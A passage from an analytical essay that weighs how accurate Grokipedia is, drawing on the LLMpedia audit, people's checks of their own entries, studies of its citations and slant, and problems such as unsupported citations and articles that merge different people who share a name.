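| True rate, against Wikipedia | 86.0% | 79.1% | 70.0% |
| False rate, against Wikipedia | 0.8% | 1.8% | 20.3% |
| Unverifiable rate, against Wikipedia | 13.2% | 19.1% | 9.7% |
| True rate, against web pages | 76.3% | 73.4% | 63.2% |

In the revised version, a model writing from memory scored 6.9 points higher than Grokipedia when checked against Wikipedia and 2.9 points higher when checked against web pages. This is surprising because Grokipedia can look things up.

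The 20.3% in the last column is a poor estimate of how often Grokipedia is wrong. It comes from the checker's older instructions, and LLMpedia's false rate fell just as steeply when those instructions changed. About half of the drop in Grokipedia's false rate was matched by a rise in "supported" rather than "unverifiable" claims, which hardly happened for LLMpedia. The checker may therefore have been especially harsh on Grokipedia under the older instructions. The texts may also have changed a little, since the average Grokipedia article in the comparison grew from 7,245 words to about 7,400 between the two versions.

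Using Wikipedia as the reference could bias this comparison in either direction. Grokipedia takes much of its text from Wikipedia, and copied sentences should pass easily. But Grok is also meant to add things that Wikipedia leaves out, and those can't be confirmed from Wikipedia even when they are true.

The web check was meant to show whether Grokipedia was losing marks only for true facts missing from Wikipedia. In the first version of the paper, Grokipedia trailed by 14.0 points when checked against Wikipedia and by 10.5 when checked against web pages, and Saeed and Razniewski concluded that missing facts weren't the only reason. The revised figures support that conclusion less well, because more than half of the gap disappears when the checker uses web pages. The remaining 2.9 points are only slightly more than chance could produce, given how much scores vary between articles.

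Even the web check probably fails to confirm some of Grokipedia's true additions, because it covers only a few pages per subject. Grok may have found a detail elsewhere, such as on a local newspaper's website or in a company's press release.

Article length is another difficulty. Grokipedia's articles average about 7,400 words and LLMpedia's about 2,000. Saeed and Razniewski point out that the checker takes ten claims from each article, so extra length doesn't automatically raise the false rate. But ten claims cover much less of a long article. At the density Min and colleagues found in ChatGPT's biographies, a 2,000-word article would have around 450 facts and a 7,400-word one around 1,700.

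The effect of the difference in length depends on which ten claims the checker picks. If most come from the opening paragraphs, they cover the part of a Grokipedia article where the facts are best known. If they come from the whole text, more of them will be minor details in Grokipedia than in the shorter article, and minor details are harder to confirm. Checking only the first 2,000 words of each article would be fairer.

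Longer articles also expose readers to more mistakes. A Grokipedia article has about 1,700 facts, so a false rate of 1.8% means about 30 contradicted facts. An LLMpedia article has about 450, so a rate of 0.8% means about four. Grokipedia's rate is only about twice as high, but someone who reads the whole article encounters seven or eight times as many mistakes, along with far more true facts.

The titles are famous subjects, which favours LLMpedia because models recall these best and searching should help most with obscure ones. Saeed and Razniewski didn't run the comparison on obscure subjects.

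The most-edited titles may also be unrepresentative of Grokipedia. Triedman and Mantzarlis found that Grok concentrated its rewriting on Wikipedia's best articles, especially biographies and articles on politics, society and history. Many of the most-edited titles probably belong to that group. An article Grok copied almost word for word would pass nearly every check against Wikipedia, so a random sample of the original 885,000 articles might well score higher than 79.1%.

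Finally, Saeed and Razniewski were testing their own system, LLMpedia. They chose the titles, the length of their articles and a checker made by the same company as the model that wrote the articles. Nothing suggests they favoured LLMpedia deliberately, and they have published their code and verdicts, so another group could repeat the comparison with a different checker.

Even a perfect repeat wouldn't show whether searching makes articles more or less accurate, because the two encyclopedias use different models and have different aims. To find out, researchers would need to have one model write the same articles with and without search.

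### People who checked their own entries

No large study seems to have had people check Grokipedia's facts, but several people have reviewed entries about themselves or their own field. They know things that no reference text contains, so they can often settle claims that an automatic checker would have to mark as unverifiable.

The most careful count comes from *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (Adair, 2026). Bill Adair, a journalism professor who founded PolitiFact, found 32 errors in Grokipedia's 5,600-word article about him and none in Wikipedia's 700-word one. Grok seemed to have made up only seven of the 32, including an award from Manhattan College.

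If Adair's 5,600-word article had as many facts per word as Min and colleagues found, it would contain about 1,260 facts, and its 32 errors would be about 2.5% of them. That is close to the 1.8% that LLMpedia's checker refuted, though the first figure comes from a single biography and the second from 1,000 famous subjects. The real error rate in Adair's article is probably higher, because the article repeats itself (it explains PolitiFact's rating scale eight times) and so has fewer separate facts than its length suggests.

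The Wikipedia article's brevity partly explains why no errors were found in it, but probably not fully. At Grokipedia's error rate, 700 words would contain four errors on average, and the chance of finding none would be about 2%. Adair thinks, however, that the Wikipedia article dwells on trivial events, underplays more important ones and includes no criticism of his work, and that Grokipedia often adds context that Wikipedia lacks.

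Other assessments depend on the kind of claim checked. In *Grokipedia's Politicized Hallucinations (About Me)*, *New York Times* reporter Charlie Savage (2026) found that his Grok-written entry got the basic details of his biography right but included false material in passages meant to add a conservative view of his work. An audit that checked mostly basic facts, such as his education and employer, would have given the same article a very good score.

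The most favourable check is *Analyzing the Mistakes in Grokipedia's Entry for Alliterative Verse* (2025), by a writer who studies the form's modern revival. The writer found no outright fabrications and thought the entry would be useful to a beginner, but called it "dangerously almost accurate". Much of the entry cited the writer's own work, so Grok had good material to draw on.

In *Grokipedia*, Larry Sanger, who helped start Wikipedia, describes several types of error in an early version of his own Grokipedia entry. He assumed that the entry was fairly representative of the site. That seems doubtful, because the entry is 5,901 words long and about a famous person in the history of online encyclopedias, whereas many of the site's six million articles have no readers.

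These checks can't be used to estimate the site's error rate. People are more likely to publish a check when they find a mistake, and most of the checked entries are about journalists or other public figures, whose biographies Grok seems to have rewritten more heavily. But the checks do confirm that the mistakes are real, which the automatic audit can't do as reliably.

### Copying, sources and slant

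Most academic studies of Grokipedia do not measure its accuracy. Some compare its wording with Wikipedia's. Yasseri and Mohammadi of Trinity College Dublin, for example, compared nearly 18,000 pairs of articles and found that Grokipedia's articles fall into two groups, one that stays close to Wikipedia and one that departs from it sharply.

Saeed and Razniewski also measured how similar the articles were to Wikipedia's, using a score that compares the words in two texts and gives more weight to unusual ones. Identical texts score 1. Grokipedia's articles scored 0.49, and LLMpedia's scored 0.26. LLMpedia still had the higher true rate, so an article can evidently keep much of Wikipedia's wording and still get facts wrong, for example by changing a date.

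Other studies look at which sources Grokipedia cites. Triedman and Mantzarlis used Wikipedia editors' ratings, which class some sources as "generally unreliable" and others as "blacklisted". Renée DiResta quotes some of their figures in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*. On controversial subjects, 85.3% of Grokipedia's articles cite at least one generally unreliable source, compared with 53% of Wikipedia's. Nearly 22% cite a blacklisted one, compared with 2.0% of Wikipedia's.

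Some of this difference could come from length. If one citation in 100 is to an unreliable source, an article with 50 citations has a 39% chance of including at least one, and an article with 200 has an 87% chance. But length can't easily explain the figures for blacklisted sources, because four times as many citations would raise 2% only to about 8%. The measure also favours Wikipedia, because its editors rate the sources and avoid those they rate badly. Still, Triedman and Mantzarlis found the same pattern with ratings by outside researchers.

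Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025) avoided both problems in *Epistemic Substitution* by sorting citations by type. They compared 1,000 pairs of much-revised articles and later added 200 pairs on subjects that Wikipedia's editors consider essential. In both sets, academic and news sources made up a smaller share of Grokipedia's citations than of Wikipedia's. The academic share was lower in 69% of the much-revised pairs and 88% of the essential ones. Grokipedia also had fewer citations per 1,000 words, so more of its text has no source to check.

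A sentence that cites a poor source is more likely to be wrong, but it can still be true. Grokipedia's entry on the "Clinton body count", a conspiracy theory that falsely blames Bill and Hillary Clinton for several deaths, cites the website InfoWars when it notes that InfoWars has published lists of the dead. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, uses this citation as an example of bad sourcing. Although InfoWars is a terrible source on how anyone died, it is a reasonable source for what it has published.

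Slant also differs from inaccuracy, because an article made up mostly of true statements can still mislead. DiResta writes that Grokipedia gives discredited researchers with retracted papers a prominent place in its coverage of vaccines and autism. A sentence such as "this researcher reported a link" may be true, and a checker that takes claims one at a time would accept it. Readers could still conclude that vaccines might cause autism.

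Yasseri and Mohammadi found signs of slant in the citations. In the articles that differ most from Wikipedia, the news sources lean further to the right, mainly on politics, history and religion.

PolitiFact came closest to linking copying with accuracy. Its reporters found that many Grokipedia articles were almost entirely lifted from Wikipedia, and described Grokipedia as error-prone where the two differ. If that is typical, the site's average error rate is a poor guide to the accuracy of any one article. A copied article on a chemical element may be as good as Wikipedia's, while a rewritten one about a politician could have dozens of mistakes.

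### What a citation establishes

In 2024, Shao, Jiang and colleagues at Stanford University built STORM, an early system for writing encyclopedia articles from sources. It first simulates conversations in which one model generates questions about the subject from several points of view and another generates answers from web pages. It then turns the answers into an outline and writes an article with citations. Experienced Wikipedia editors who reviewed the articles found that they repeated the bias of their sources and sometimes connected unrelated facts.

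STORM cites pages that it retrieved before writing. When people paste a chatbot's text into Wikipedia, the link between the text and its cited sources can be much weaker. Wiki Education, a nonprofit that supports university courses in which students write for Wikipedia, studied student articles that detection software had flagged as AI-generated. Few of them cited invented sources. Much more often, an article cited a real source on the right subject that didn't contain the information attributed to it.

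The likely reason is that the model wrote the sentence from memory and then supplied a source that looked suitable. Such a sentence has all the weaknesses of LLMpedia's claims, but looks better because it has a footnote. Checking that the source exists won't reveal the problem, so an editor has to read it, which may take longer than writing the sentence properly would have.

A sentence can be true even if its citation doesn't support it. For example, a model may correctly state the year a school opened but cite a history of the town that doesn't mention the school. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* found that many claims in Wikipedia's own articles aren't supported by their citations either.

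A false claim can also match its cited source. Grokipedia's original entry on DiResta stated that her team at the Stanford Internet Observatory had censored 22 million tweets during the 2020 election. The team had not, but the entry cited someone who had made the claim. A checker that compared the sentence with its citation would probably call it supported. The same claim would be unverifiable against a reference text that doesn't mention the tweets, and refuted by an accurate account of the team's work.

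An audit of articles with citations therefore needs to check separately whether the cited source and an independent reference support each claim. LLMpedia's audit used only an independent reference, which was the only option for its own articles because they have no citations. It did the same for Grokipedia, ignoring the sources that Grok cites. Checking those sources would probably have settled many of the 19.1% of claims that couldn't be settled using Wikipedia, though the checker would have had to judge how far to trust each source.

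Mistaken identity is hard to catch with either verdict. Grokipedia has an article on Adair the journalist and another that merges him with Bill Adair, a baseball player and coach who died in 2002. According to the merged article, Adair hit 20 home runs in a season for the Montgomery Rebels, managed the Chicago White Sox in 1970, then studied at Arizona State University and won a Pulitzer Prize. Saeed and Razniewski found similar cases, including a politician merged with a basketball player and three men named Martin Schmidt combined in one article.

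Each sentence in such an article can have a real source that supports it, because each is true of somebody with that name, but the article wrongly combines facts about different people. LLMpedia's checker would often miss this error too. If it compared the merged article with Wikipedia's page on the journalist, it would find nothing about baseball and, under the silence rule, would label the home runs unverifiable. To find the error reliably, a checker would first have to identify which Bill Adair each source is about.
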